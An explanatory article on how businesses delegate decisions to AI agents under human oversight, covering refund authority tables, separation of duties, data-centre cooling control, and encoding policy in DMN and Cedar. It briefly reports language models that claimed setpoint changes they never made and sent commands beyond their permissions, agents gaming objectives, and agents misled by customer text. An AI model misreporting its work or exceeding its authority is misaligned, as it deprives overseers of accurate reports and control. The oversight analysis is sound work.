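# AI systems that carry out business decisions under human supervision: how authority and limits are written into the software

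## From reports to systems that carry out decisions

An AI decision system is software that makes business decisions and carries them out within limits set by an organisation. It may pay a refund, change a price, order stock or correct a customer's record. People supervise it by approving some of its actions beforehand, watching the others, and stepping in when something goes wrong. For decades, most business software only collected figures and showed them to an employee, who decided what to do and then typed the decision into another program.

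A hypothetical online retailer receives 100,000 refund requests a month. Its AI system may refund up to $200 per request without asking anyone, but a member of staff must approve larger refunds. One of this morning's requests is for $140 on order 812.

### Four ways to handle one refund

The oldest way to support business decisions with software is a dashboard, a screen of charts and totals. It can show that refund requests are up this week, but an employee has to open the request for order 812, decide whether to refund it, and make the payment. Alternatively, a model can show the employee a recommendation beside the request, such as "pay $140, probably damaged in transit". The employee can follow or ignore it, but still makes the payment by hand.

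The retailer can also let the system act after approval. The software prepares the payment and waits for an employee to confirm it. An approval is a recorded decision, by a person or an authorised system, that a proposed action may go ahead. Engineers call the arrangement a "human in the loop" when a person approves each action before it happens. Finally, the retailer can let the system act alone within limits. Since $140 is under the $200 limit, the system sends the money at once. A person watches the stream of payments and can intervene, which engineers call a "human on the loop".

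A system that recommends payments and one that makes them after approval look much alike to an employee, because a person makes the final decision in both cases. But only the second system can move money, so a fault in its approval step can result in a payment nobody agreed to. A fault in a system that only recommends produces a bad suggestion, because that system has no access to the payment system.

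To let the system act alone, the retailer has to grant it a decision right, the recognised authority to make a given kind of decision. The retailer also needs guardrails, such as the $200 ceiling. These are limits on what the system may do, enforced by software or procedure.

### One turn of the loop

A system that acts alone usually runs as a closed loop. It observes, decides, acts and uses the measured result in its next decision, without a person carrying out each step. A thermostat does this with a single number, but handling order 812 requires more information.

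In the first step, observation, the system reads the customer's message, the order record, the courier's delivery scan and the customer's earlier refunds, and produces one description of the case. People have already chosen which records it may read. If the delivery scan belongs to a different parcel, the mistake can carry through to every later step.

The deciding part of the system uses that description to produce a proposal. In the newest systems, this part is an agent, an AI model that chooses steps and uses software tools to complete a task. Its proposal is a tool call, which is a request to another program, here "refund order 812 by $140". In a routine case, no person is involved at this point, and no money has moved yet.

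The software next checks the proposed refund against the retailer's codified policy, which is its rules written so that a computer can apply them to a case. A program called the policy engine compares the proposal and the facts of the case with these rules, then allows or refuses the refund. The enforcement point is the place in the software that holds the payment until the policy engine has returned a result. The policy engine would refuse a $350 refund, and the case would go to an employee with authority to decide it, which is called an escalation. People still write the rules and decide the escalated cases.

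The system then makes the permitted tool call, and $140 leaves the retailer's account. How much a mistake matters depends on whether it can be undone or compensated for. A wrong status on an order is reversible, because the system can change it back. A wrongly delayed refund is compensable, because the retailer cannot give back the lost weeks but can pay the refund with something extra for the trouble. An email that reveals one customer's address to another is irreversible.

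The system should also record the facts it used, the proposal, the policy engine's decision, any approval, and the payment system's confirmation, so that staff and auditors can reconstruct the case later. If a retailer kept only its agent's own account, the log could include refunds that were never paid. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language models adjust the settings of a working air-handling plant at a South Korean research institute. In at least four of 14 runs, the models reported changes they had not made. In one run, the model issued no commands for three hours and ten minutes but reported five changes, four of them with confirming readings.

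Last, the system measures the results, such as whether the customer complained again or the returned parcel turned out to be empty, and uses them to adjust later decisions. People choose what to measure and look at samples. An employee who disagrees with a decision can replace it by entering an override. This step is difficult for refunds because evidence of fraud may take weeks to arrive, and by then the system will have decided tens of thousands of other requests in the same way.

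### Rules, predictions and language models

The part that decides can be a language model, but for a long time it was usually a set of fixed rules. Someone writes "if the parcel came back within 30 days, pay", and the program does exactly that every time. Anyone can read the rule and foresee the outcome, but it is hard to write rules that cover every situation. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the rule-based program that runs the cooling in most large buildings. It switches equipment on and off and gives each machine a target value, called a setpoint. Engineers find it hard to write a program that stays efficient in all weather and at all loads, and the equipment changes as it ages.

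A predictive model learns from past records instead. It might estimate a 3% chance that the claim on order 812 is fraudulent. To turn that estimate into a decision, somebody has to add a threshold ("pay if below 5%") or a search that tries many possible actions and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. The threshold is easy to read, but it is usually hard to tell why the model estimated 3%.

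A language-model agent can work from a customer's free-form message, such as one explaining that a neighbour took in the parcel and then moved away. The agent picks its own steps, so it can handle requests that no rule's author foresaw, but it may also take actions that nobody expected. Joo and Kim gave their agents a goal, such as raising the chamber temperature by 0.6 °C, and permission to change one setpoint. The controlled value reached its target band in 12 of the 14 runs. During the runs the agents sent 61 commands, and a separate safety layer rejected 25 of them. Fifteen targeted a setpoint outside the agent's permission, nine exceeded a cumulative limit, and one was too large a step. The experimenters had deliberately not told the agents which setpoint they were allowed to change, so the rejections partly reflect the design of the test, but without the safety layer those commands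 would have gone to real equipment.

*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air conditioning, recommends using language models only as advisers in closed-loop control and leaving the decision to conventional methods. Business systems can combine all three methods. The retailer's agent uses a language model to read the message, a predictive model to score the risk of fraud, and a fixed rule to enforce the $200 limit.

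### Google's data-centre cooling, 2016 to 2018

The best-documented move from recommending to acting took place in Google's data centres, where cooling the servers takes a lot of electricity. Evans and Gao (2016) gave the company's account of the first stage in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*. The data-centre team and researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wanted something better than rules because each building is different and because the machinery, the weather and the operators' choices interact in ways that formulas miss.

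They trained groups of neural networks on years of sensor readings of temperatures, power, pump speeds and setpoints. One group predicted power usage effectiveness, the building's total energy use divided by that of the computing equipment. Two more predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the team could check a recommendation against the operating limits before anyone followed it. In a live test, the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40%. The chart Google published with this figure shows one typical day, when power usage effectiveness dropped after the recommendations were turned on and jumped back after they were turned off.

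At this stage operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves. They learned from the recommendations, for instance that spreading the cooling load over more machines saved energy. But according to the company's account, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), operators also told the developers that implementing the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the same savings were possible without the manual step.

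In the 2018 system, cloud software reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system picks the combination predicted to use the least energy within the safety limits. Before sending the instructions to the building, the cloud software checks them against a list of limits that the operators wrote. The building's own control system then checks them against a second list before carrying them out.

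The system also throws out actions whose effects it cannot predict with confidence. Gamble and Gao give no formula, but Luo and colleagues, who used a similar algorithm in other buildings, do. They train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and look at how far the predictions disagree. Suppose some measurement must stay at or below a limit *u*. For each candidate action the networks give an average prediction μ and a spread σ, and the action survives only if

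μ + ασ ≤ u,

where α sets the degree of caution. Say the limit is 25 °C, α is 2, and the average prediction is 24 °C. With a spread of 0.4 the sum is 24.8 and the action stays. With a spread of 0.8 it is 25.6 and the action goes, although the best guess is the same 24 °C in both cases. (The numbers are invented.) The test protects against uncertainty that shows up as disagreement. If all the networks are wrong together, it does nothing.

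Operators could turn off AI control at any time, and the building would return smoothly to its ordinary rules. If the system breached the safety limits, it switched automatically to a neutral state. Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range than it could have, accepting smaller savings as a result.

Those savings, measured in energy per unit of cooling against the sites' own record before AI control, were 12% at launch and about 30% about nine months later. The 40% and 30% figures use different measures and come from different tests, so the gap between them does not show that removing people reduced the savings. Both figures come from the company itself. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls the 40% the industry's best-known benchmark and warns that such figures may be a poor guide to what another operator would save.

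### What later plants found

Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, ran the most careful comparison. For three months, at a university and a mixed-use commercial building, their learned system alternated days in control with Trane's rule-based program, which engineers had tuned beforehand. The researchers compared only hours with similar weather and load. The learned system used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Much of the work went into defining the limits, 59 on the actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. A building manager could immediately tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but found it very hard to list every unacceptable situation in advance. Some sets of limits left no permitted action.

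Other operators have since reported letting software control their cooling directly, mostly using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from a numerical reward. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a model that has set the airflow in a pilot region since 2021. Fan energy there fell by 20% and water use by 4%. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports on software that controlled cooling at a commercial data centre in China for over 2,000 hours in 2024. Cooling efficiency improved by 14% to 21%, and temperatures stayed within their limits. The operator first let the software control four cooling units in a room, then six, then all of them.

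A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, followed almost the same path as Google. Operators there adjusted two valves on a distillation tower about every 15 minutes. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which the system's vendor sponsored, reports that they entered the software's recommendations by hand for six months before it took over the valves in January 2022. It ran for 35 days without a manual takeover and has now been in routine use for more than four years, using about 40% less steam than manual control. The vendor's own account, Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, says that operators could stop the AI, but that several times during the 35 days, when it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of, they phoned a colleague to ask whether it was all right to do so.

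These results come from people who built, sold or ran the systems, and failures are less likely to be published. The wider research also provides weaker evidence than the headline savings suggest. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) classified 28 control studies from their abstracts. Eighteen had tested their method only in simulation, while five had tested it on physical hardware or in a production facility. The reported savings overlapped so much that the reviewers could not rank the methods.

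Most data centre operators remain wary of letting AI control equipment. In the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) asked operators what they would trust a properly trained AI system to do. While 71% would trust it to analyse sensor data or prioritise alarms, only 31% would let it choose setpoints within fixed ranges, down from 35% a year earlier, and 16% would let it change equipment configurations.

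Cooling is also well suited to a closed loop. Unlike refunds, it has a numerical goal, results that appear within the hour, and nobody trying to falsify the temperature readings.

### Whether a person should have the last word

Some people think that decisions with real consequences should stay in an open loop, where software gathers evidence and proposes a conclusion but a person makes the final judgement. TechRadar's *What fighter pilots can teach us about enterprise AI decisions*, an opinion piece by a software company's product chief, gives accountability as the reason. A person who weighs the evidence and decides is answerable for the outcome, but if the software makes the decision itself, no particular person is responsible for the reasoning, and often nobody can recover it afterwards.

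The usual argument for letting software carry out decisions is about volume and speed. Constellation Research's *Why Dashboards Die and Decision Loops Win*, an analyst's article that also promotes a report on automating decisions, says that companies usually have enough information but lack the capacity to act on it, so fraud warnings go unread and claims sit in queues. It recommends starting with routine decisions such as matching invoices and reordering stock, which repeat often, are easy to measure and have an obvious owner.

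For the retailer, "impractical" means that careful review of every request is expensive and quick review may be worth little. If an employee needs three minutes to review a request properly, 100,000 requests a month take 5,000 hours, or about 31 full-time staff. Companies do employ departments of that size. At ten seconds per request, two people could manage, but it is doubtful that they could judge each request in that time. Experiments on how many errors supervisors catch bear directly on that doubt. Google's operators had complained about much the same effort when they were still carrying out the software's recommendations by hand.

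The two sides disagree partly because one is thinking of consequential decisions and the other of routine ones. The two kinds are hard to tell apart. A $140 refund is small to the retailer but may not be to the customer. And if the system wrongly pays $140 on 1% of the month's requests, the retailer loses $140,000, even though no single decision would have seemed consequential. Someone can still be accountable in a closed loop, because the manager who set the $200 limit can answer for everything the system does under it. But that manager is then answering for a whole class of cases, most of which no one will look at, and has to choose which cases to include with that in mind.

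## Which decisions the system may take and which stay with people

A manager who chooses which refunds the software may pay without human approval is assigning decision rights. Companies have long had to do this with employees, and economists worked out much of the reasoning decades ago. As *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out, most of that work predates modern AI and does not consider AI models as decision-makers. Only some of it carries over easily to software.

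### Knowledge and conflicting aims

In *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, Jensen and Meckling (1992) define a decision right as the right to decide on an action and to take it. By that definition, a system that only recommends refunds has no decision right.

They call knowledge "general" if it is easy to pass on, like a price, and "specific" if it is hard to pass on, like a machine operator's feel for the quirks of one machine. To get a good decision, a company can give the decision-maker the knowledge or let someone who already has it decide.

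Moving the decision has its own cost, because employees have aims that differ from the company's. Let *d* be the number of levels between the chief executive and whoever decides. The total cost is

C(d) = I(d) + A(d),

where I is the cost of poor information and A is the cost of conflicting aims, including the cost of the controls that keep those aims in check. As the decision moves down towards the people who know most about it, I falls and A rises. The best level is the one where a further step down would save as much on I as it adds to A, or −I′(d) = A′(d). Even there, the company makes some bad decisions for both reasons.

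Software can read the order record, the delivery scan and the customer's refund history in seconds. But if a warehouse worker unpacks a returned coat and smells cigarette smoke, the system has no record of it unless the returns form has a box for it. Jensen and Meckling explain why adding that box is harder than it sounds. Afterwards it is obvious that a particular fact would have been easy to pass on, but somebody had to know beforehand that it would matter.

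They also found that information technology can move decisions either up or down a company's hierarchy. Mrs. Fields, a chain of cookie shops, used it to send detailed instructions from headquarters to its shops, sometimes by the hour. J.C. Penney, a department-store chain, used satellite television to show goods to local managers, who then chose their own stock. An automated refund system is more like Mrs. Fields. It moves judgement from many service employees to the few people who write the system's rules and instructions, even though it looks like delegation.

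*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that agents' behaviour can depart from what their users want, even though most agents at the time of writing arguably had no hidden agenda. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says this happens partly because nobody can write out an objective completely. An agent told to resolve tickets quickly, for example, may close them unresolved. An agent also reads material that its employer never sees, such as a seller's web page or, in the retailer's case, a customer's message, and may act on information the employer would have rejected. When an agent has wider powers, people review less and more can go wrong.

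With employees, a company can narrow the gap by measuring their work and rewarding or punishing them. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, examines which workplace controls also work for software. A company can turn a procedure into codified policy, and a supervisor's intervention into an approval step. But an agent has no career or reputation to protect, and a company cannot assume the agent will avoid an action that is permitted but plainly unwise. An employee who sees the tenth claim this week for a broken vase from the same street will probably stop and ask someone, but an agent may not, especially if it sees only one claim at a time.

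That leaves the retailer relying heavily on rules, which Jensen and Meckling call the most primitive form of control. People write rules without knowing the circumstances of each case, so the rules block some good actions along with the bad ones. This is less of a problem for software, because a program can check hundreds of detailed exceptions that no employee would remember, although somebody still has to think of them.

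### Separating proposal from approval

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide a decision into four steps: initiation (making a proposal), ratification, implementation, and monitoring of the results. They group initiation and implementation as "decision management", and ratification and monitoring as "decision control". A sole owner can safely do all four, because the owner pays for any mistakes. They argue that where the people who decide do not bear most of the financial consequences, the organisations that survive are those where nobody has exclusive management and control of the same decision.

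Their evidence is that large corporations, professional partnerships, mutual funds and nonprofits all separate the two in similar ways. They observed which organisations exist, but did not compare losses between organisations that separated the steps and those that did not. Still, the reasoning applies especially strongly to software, because it bears none of the consequences of its decisions.

On order 812, the agent initiates the refund by proposing to pay $140, and the policy engine ratifies it. Staff monitor refunds by checking samples of those already paid. Fama and Jensen expect the same person to initiate and implement a decision, but *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends a stricter division for AI agents, in which the model only proposes actions and separate software authorises and executes them. The agent then cannot get approval for one payment and make a different one.

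If the agent could edit the policy, it could approve its own proposals, so someone else must control changes to the policy.

Accountants call this division "separation of duties". Fama and Jensen mention auditors' advice that an employee responsible for billing should not also receive or record customers' payments. At the retailer, the risk is greatest when a customer has closed the card used for the purchase and wants the refund sent to a bank account. The retailer bars whoever proposes a payee from releasing the payment. A dishonest employee, or an agent misled by a forged message, then cannot redirect the money alone.

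*ContextNest* (2026) describes software that enforces a similar rule for documents that AI systems rely on. Nobody, including senior reviewers, can publish a version they wrote. The check is in the interface that every program must use to change a document's status, so it still works if someone tampers with the screen that staff use. A payee check belongs in the equivalent place in the payment software.

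Two copies of one agent, each with its own login, would technically satisfy such a rule, but if one copy accepts a forged message, the other probably will too. For a new payee, the retailer needs an approver who uses different evidence, such as an employee who phones the number already on the customer's account.

### Automating some parts of a decision more than others

Engineers have often described automation with a single scale. The best-known one, by Sheridan and Verplank, has ten levels. At the lowest level, the computer gives no help. At successively higher levels, it suggests one option, acts if a person approves, or acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. At the highest level, it acts without regard to any person.

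Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single scale of automation levels with four. A designer sets a separate level for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so a designer who automates one function must consider what work remains for the person.

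If a $600 refund is above the system's limit, the software gathers the records and estimates the risk of fraud, an employee decides whether to approve the refund, and the software makes the payment if it is approved. Three of these four functions are almost fully automated, but the decision is not. A single autonomy score for the system would hide this difference. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with supply chains, likewise warns against equating the authority a company delegates with autonomy. An agent could collect evidence for an hour without help and still have no authority to pay a refund.

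Leaving the choice to a person does not guarantee that the person has much influence over it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide on paper, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. If the software selects the three records that the employee sees and puts "pay $600" above them, it may hold most of the real authority. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Great Power Shift*, written in collaboration with the technology company TCS, presents the same change more favourably. It predicts that power will move from people who make decisions to people and machines that design the choices, and argues that executives should answer for that design. For the $600 refund, the employee needs at least access to the original message and photographs, and enough time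 to look at them.

### The AI Decision Matrix

These theories explain why a company might divide decisions between people and software, but they offer little help in sorting a long list of real decisions. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to sort them. The researchers, two from the MIT Center for Information Systems Research and two from the University of Münster, held 30 interviews in 2025 and 2026 with 27 executives at nine global companies in telecommunications, financial services, manufacturing and law.

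Their AI Decision Matrix sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is low when the data clearly determine the answer, and high when several interpretations are reasonable. Risk is low when a mistake has little effect and the company can reverse it, and high when a mistake does serious financial, operational or reputational damage. This gives four types of decision. For each, the researchers assign three activities to people or AI: framing the decision (defining the problem, the constraints and what counts as success), acting on it, and learning from the outcome.

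| Type | Ambiguity | Risk | Who frames | Who acts | Who learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | People, by writing the rules in advance | AI | AI, while a human process owner watches for patterns |
| Consequential | Low | High | People, who set the acceptable risk and the guardrails | AI, while people monitor it and handle exceptions | A human risk owner with authority to change the system |
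| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI together | AI, while people monitor it | The people or teams using the AI |
| Strategic | High | High | Executive sponsors | People, with support from AI | Executive sponsors |

The main example is One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that had more than 50 AI agents running in early 2026. One agent helps with the routine decision of choosing the audience for a marketing campaign. It turns a marketer's request into a database query, which has cut the time needed by 60%. Marketing staff still review each audience before a campaign starts, although they may give the agent more freedom as their confidence grows.

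Upgrading a customer's plan or opening a support ticket is a consequential decision. Agents resolve more than 60% of the questions that customers ask in the company's app. Leaders set one absolute constraint, that the company must never get a customer's price wrong, and use it to decide which customer interactions to automate and which need a human in the loop. An average accuracy target would still allow errors, since an agent that quoted the right price 99.9% of the time would give 100 wrong prices in 100,000 quotes. The constraint therefore favours taking the price directly from the price list over letting a language model compose it.

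The company treats ideas and content for marketing campaigns as exploratory, because staff can correct a poor draft before anyone outside sees it. Its marketing teams are now developing campaigns that agents would run from start to finish and adapt to customers' behaviour. Sebastian and colleagues see this as a move from exploratory to strategic decisions, which raises new questions about who is accountable.

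Balancing demand and capacity in the phone network is a strategic decision. Fifteen agents analyse network data, and others coordinate them. One agent recommends how to manage power use, but people decide, because saving power may mean worse service for some customers. Even so, the company has gradually added more closed-loop automation among its network agents, so parts of a decision classed as strategic can evidently become automatic.

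These interviews show how executives describe the division of work, but they can't show that the division works well. The companies had agreed to take part, and many of the executives were responsible for the projects they described. One New Zealand approved some of the material about itself, and member companies fund the research centre. The interviews also provide no comparison with similar companies that divided their decisions differently. Readers can't tell from the figure for resolved questions how many answers were wrong or how many customers gave up. The researchers didn't test whether two managers would put the same decision in the same box.

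That last problem comes up in refunds. Suppose a customer claims $140 for a broken lamp, and the courier has already reported the damage, so the data are enough to decide the claim. Another customer says a $140 parcel never came, but the courier's scan shows a delivery. The amount at risk is the same, but the second claim is far more ambiguous.

A single refund and the rule that allows it also belong in different boxes of the matrix. Consequential decisions are well-defined ones that affect many people or significant resources. Paying $140 on order 812 is therefore routine, but adopting the rule that allows it is consequential, so the rule needs careful testing and a human risk owner.

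### Naming an owner

One New Zealand deploys an agent only if it has a named business owner, who is accountable for its results and for improving it. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles the company's accounts. A finance manager in the AI and data team worked with engineers to build it and look after it day to day. This division makes sense because a chief financial officer has the authority to stop the agent but probably not the time to check its work.

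*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for giving agents verifiable identities, separates ownership from delegation. Ownership ties an agent to the person responsible for it, and delegation gives the agent a right to act for a limited time. The retailer's head of customer service could therefore remain the refund agent's owner after its right to pay refunds expired.

A company is likely to be answerable for its software whether or not it names an owner for it. International Business Times' *AI Safety for Business*, an opinion piece by a former trial lawyer, cites a Canadian tribunal's decision to hold Air Canada responsible for wrong refund advice from its chatbot. The lawyer also observes that companies often don't ask who approved a tool or who can switch it off. Naming an owner answers those questions before something goes wrong, provided the owner can actually switch the system off.

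### The refund authority table

The retailer can now write down who may grant which refund. The amounts below are totals for an order, including earlier refunds, so nobody can avoid a limit by splitting a refund. The $200 threshold depends on what a review costs and how much the retailer loses on wrong refunds.

| Total refund on the order | Who may grant it | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
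| Up to $200 | The AI system | Gathers the evidence, decides and pays |
| Over $200 and up to $1,000 | A service employee | Gathers the evidence, then pays if the employee approves |
| Over $1,000 | A manager | Gathers the evidence, then pays if the manager approves |
| More than the customer paid | Nobody | Refuses the payment |

The last row overrides the others. If a customer paid $90 for an order, nobody can refund $140 on it, even though $140 is well under the system's limit. Jensen and Meckling's reasoning supports an absolute ban here, because they consider fixed rules efficient when the forbidden act, such as theft, is almost never in the company's interest. If the retailer wants to compensate a customer for a ruined birthday, it can create a separate kind of payment with its own limits. The ban also holds if someone steals a manager's password. The drawback is some delay when the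 order record is wrong, because someone has to correct it before the refund can go out.

A manager usually knows less about a broken lamp than the employee who spoke to the customer. Large refunds still go to the manager because a mistake or a dishonest approval costs more. The manager therefore needs the employee's notes with the case, or the retailer will gain control but make the decision with worse information.

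The $200 figure is a ceiling, and the system does not have to decide every case below it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a suitable order for the checks. Software first blocks whatever the rules forbid, then approves actions that the rules class as low-risk, and sends everything else to a person. The classification depends on whether someone can undo the action and how much damage a mistake would do. People begin to click "approve" by reflex when too many cases reach them, but sending them too few lets irreversible mistakes through.

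Under this arrangement, the claim for the lamp goes straight to payment, and the claim for the parcel that never came goes to an employee because the evidence conflicts. Payments companies appear to use similar tests. In the PYMNTS trade-press article *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval*, the executives give the size of a payment, unfamiliar activity and conflicting information as reasons to involve a person.

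### Having a tool and having authority to use it

The agent needs access to the retailer's refund tool to pay $140 on order 812, and the same access probably lets it pay $900 on order 813. Although both payments are technically possible, whether the agent has the authority to make one depends on the particular payment.

Software often fails to make this distinction. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) examines the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Users typically approve a whole tool rather than each use of it. For example, a tool might connect an agent to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. A user who approves the tool so the agent can review one public problem report may also give the agent access to every project the tool can reach.

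*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that, besides checking the login, the software has to establish whose authority the agent is using, for which task and within what limits. Suppose an employee approves a $600 refund on one order. The agent may use the employee's authority to make that payment, but not to pay $600 on the next order. If a manager asks the agent to summarise the week's complaints, a complaint containing the words "refund this order" does not give the agent the manager's authority to pay.

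An agent can also lose authority because conditions change, even if the agent itself does not. Shajari's example is a trading agent that its owner tested in ordinary market conditions. Those tests are a poor guide to how the agent will perform in a severe disruption, so it might have to get human approval for its trades or go back to making recommendations. A courier strike that makes delivery scans unreliable could justify a similar reduction in authority at the retailer.

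Banks do not necessarily make these distinctions for a company. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing on US law, explains that a business and its bank can agree on a security procedure for payment orders. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the business is generally bound by the payment even if nobody authorised it. An agent with valid credentials could send a $900 bank transfer that the authority table forbids, and the retailer would probably bear the loss. The retailer's own software therefore has to stop the transfer before the order reaches the bank.

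## Turning written policy into rules a computer can apply

The retailer's authority table settles who may grant a refund, but not when a customer should get one. That part of a policy is usually prose, which managers wrote for staff to read. Suppose the staff handbook contains this paragraph:

> Customers get their money back if the item arrived damaged or they send it back within 30 days and it was not a final-sale item. The AI system may refund up to $200 on an order, and larger refunds need approval. Never refund more than the customer paid. Staff may also make a reasonable gesture of goodwill.

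A new employee could start work with a written policy and ask a colleague about unusual cases, but whoever turns the policy into code has to decide those cases beforehand.

### From a paragraph to a table

The work begins with a list of the facts that the paragraph depends on, and a source for each.

| Fact | Source |
|---|---|
| Amount of the new refund | The agent's tool call |
| Earlier refunds on the order | Payment records |
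| Amount the customer paid | Order record |
| Delivery date | Courier's delivery scan |
| Date the customer sent the item back | Courier's collection scan |
| Damage in transit | Courier's damage report |
| Final-sale item or not | Product catalogue on the day of sale |

Only the amount of the new refund comes from the agent. If the agent also filled in the damage field, a customer could write "your courier has already confirmed the damage" and perhaps get a refund. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns about the difference between trusted data and data supplied by the model in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. In its example, a customer's membership tier comes from a login token that the language model cannot alter, while the order size comes from the model's tool call. A rule can limit the order size the model submits, but it cannot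 verify that the size is true. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a program that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. It accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, and ignores anything the agent asserts. The retailer has to be stricter and not accept customers' messages as proof of damage, because customers have a reason to lie about it.

The retailer next defines the conditions. "Within 30 days" needs a start and an end, so the retailer counts from the delivery scan to the collection scan, which keeps a slow return delivery from disqualifying anyone. The handbook's first sentence is harder because it has the form "A or B and C", which AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* lists among the common mistakes. The final-sale restriction could apply to every refund, even for a vase that arrives broken, or only to refunds for customers who changed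 their minds. Staff have probably handled such vases both ways for years without noticing. The retailer picks the second, more generous reading, which makes the restriction an exception to the 30-day rule alone.

The default applies to every case the handbook paragraph does not mention. The retailer already sends an employee any claim for a parcel that never arrived, and it chooses to do the same with these cases rather than have the software pay or refuse them automatically. This takes staff time and makes some honest customers wait, but it prevents the software from paying a kind of claim that nobody considered.

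Someone then has to test each limit at its exact value and just beyond it. The software should accept a total of $200.00 but not $200.01, and day 30 but not day 31. After an earlier refund of $150, it should allow another $50 but not $50.01. The tests should also include values that make no sense. A refund of minus $50 satisfies "up to $200", and it would lower the order's running total, leaving room for a larger refund later. The rule therefore also has to require an amount above zero, which a staff handbook would not normally state.

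A decision table is a convenient way to write all this down, and DMN (Decision Model and Notation) is the standard format. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, studied DMN models behind a Dutch government website where people check whether they need an environmental permit. One model uses four yes-or-no answers about a planned wind turbine to determine whether the owner has to notify the authorities. The retailer's table covers refunds above zero and has seven rows. A dash means the fact makes no difference.

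| Row | Total refund against amount paid | Total refund on the order | Courier reported damage | Sent back within 30 days | Final sale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More | – | – | – | – | Refuse |
| 2 | Same or less | Up to $200 | Yes | – | – | Pay |
| 3 | Same or less | Up to $200 | No | Yes | No | Pay |
| 4 | Same or less | Up to $200 | No | Yes | Yes | Ask an employee |
| 5 | Same or less | Up to $200 | No | No | – | Ask an employee |
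| 6 | Same or less | Over $200, up to $1,000 | – | – | – | Ask an employee |
| 7 | Same or less | Over $1,000 | – | – | – | Ask a manager |

Every DMN table has a "hit policy", which determines the result when a case matches several rows. This table uses "unique", meaning that no case may match more than one row. A program can check this, and also that every possible case matches some row. Under the "first" policy, the software would use the first matching row from the top. The table could then be shorter, but moving a row might change who gets paid.

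### The same rule in Cedar

Cedar is Amazon's open-source language for rules about who may do what. Each rule permits or forbids an action by some user or program (the "principal") on some object (the "resource"), under stated conditions. The retailer's rules for its AI system might look like this, with all amounts in cents:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"pay_refund",
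  resource
)
when {
  context.refund_cents > 0 &&
  context.total_cents <= 20000 &&
  (context.damage_reported ||
   (context has days_to_return &&
    context.days_to_return <= 30 &&
    !context.final_sale))
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"pay_refund",
  resource
)
when { context.total_cents > context.paid_cents };
```

The symbols `&&`, `||` and `!` stand for "and", "or" and "not". The rule includes the `has` condition because a customer who has sent nothing back has no return date. Amounts are in cents, so if someone typed 200 instead of 20000, the system could pay no more than two dollars.

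AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains how Cedar combines rules. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and one matching prohibition overrides any number of permissions. The order of the rules makes no difference. On order 812, the customer paid $140, the courier reported damage, and the agent proposes to refund $140. Only the permission matches, so Cedar allows the payment. If the agent proposes a $140 refund on a $90 order, both rules match and Cedar denies it. For the parcel that never came, neither rule matches, so Cedar denies that payment too. Cedar can only allow or deny a request, so other software must decide whether a denied request goes to an employee, a manager or nowhere.

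The prohibition applies to every refund, including those allowed by permissions written later. Since Cedar denies everything by default, the retailer could instead have added "and no more than the customer paid" to the existing permission, but that condition would limit only that permission. If someone later wrote another permission, for refunds of up to $400 to loyal customers, and forgot about the amount paid, the prohibition would still apply. AWS recommends prohibitions for this purpose.

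An exception to a prohibition only lifts the prohibition, but it is easy to misread as permission. Under the rule "Forbid refunds after 90 days unless the item arrived damaged", another rule must still permit refunds for damaged items. Missing facts can also cause errors. In the system that Yu and colleagues built, a missing fact blocks a payment that requires it, but also stops a prohibition that depends on it from taking effect. Their program therefore writes requirements for confirmation and authorisation as conditions that a call must meet, where possible. The retailer can protect itself by refusing any request that omits the amount paid.

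### How Amazon's tool drafts and checks rules

Few customer-service managers will write Cedar rules by hand. In March, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the general release of a tool that drafts them from plain English. AgentCore is AWS's platform for running agents, and its gateway applies the rules to an agent's tool calls.

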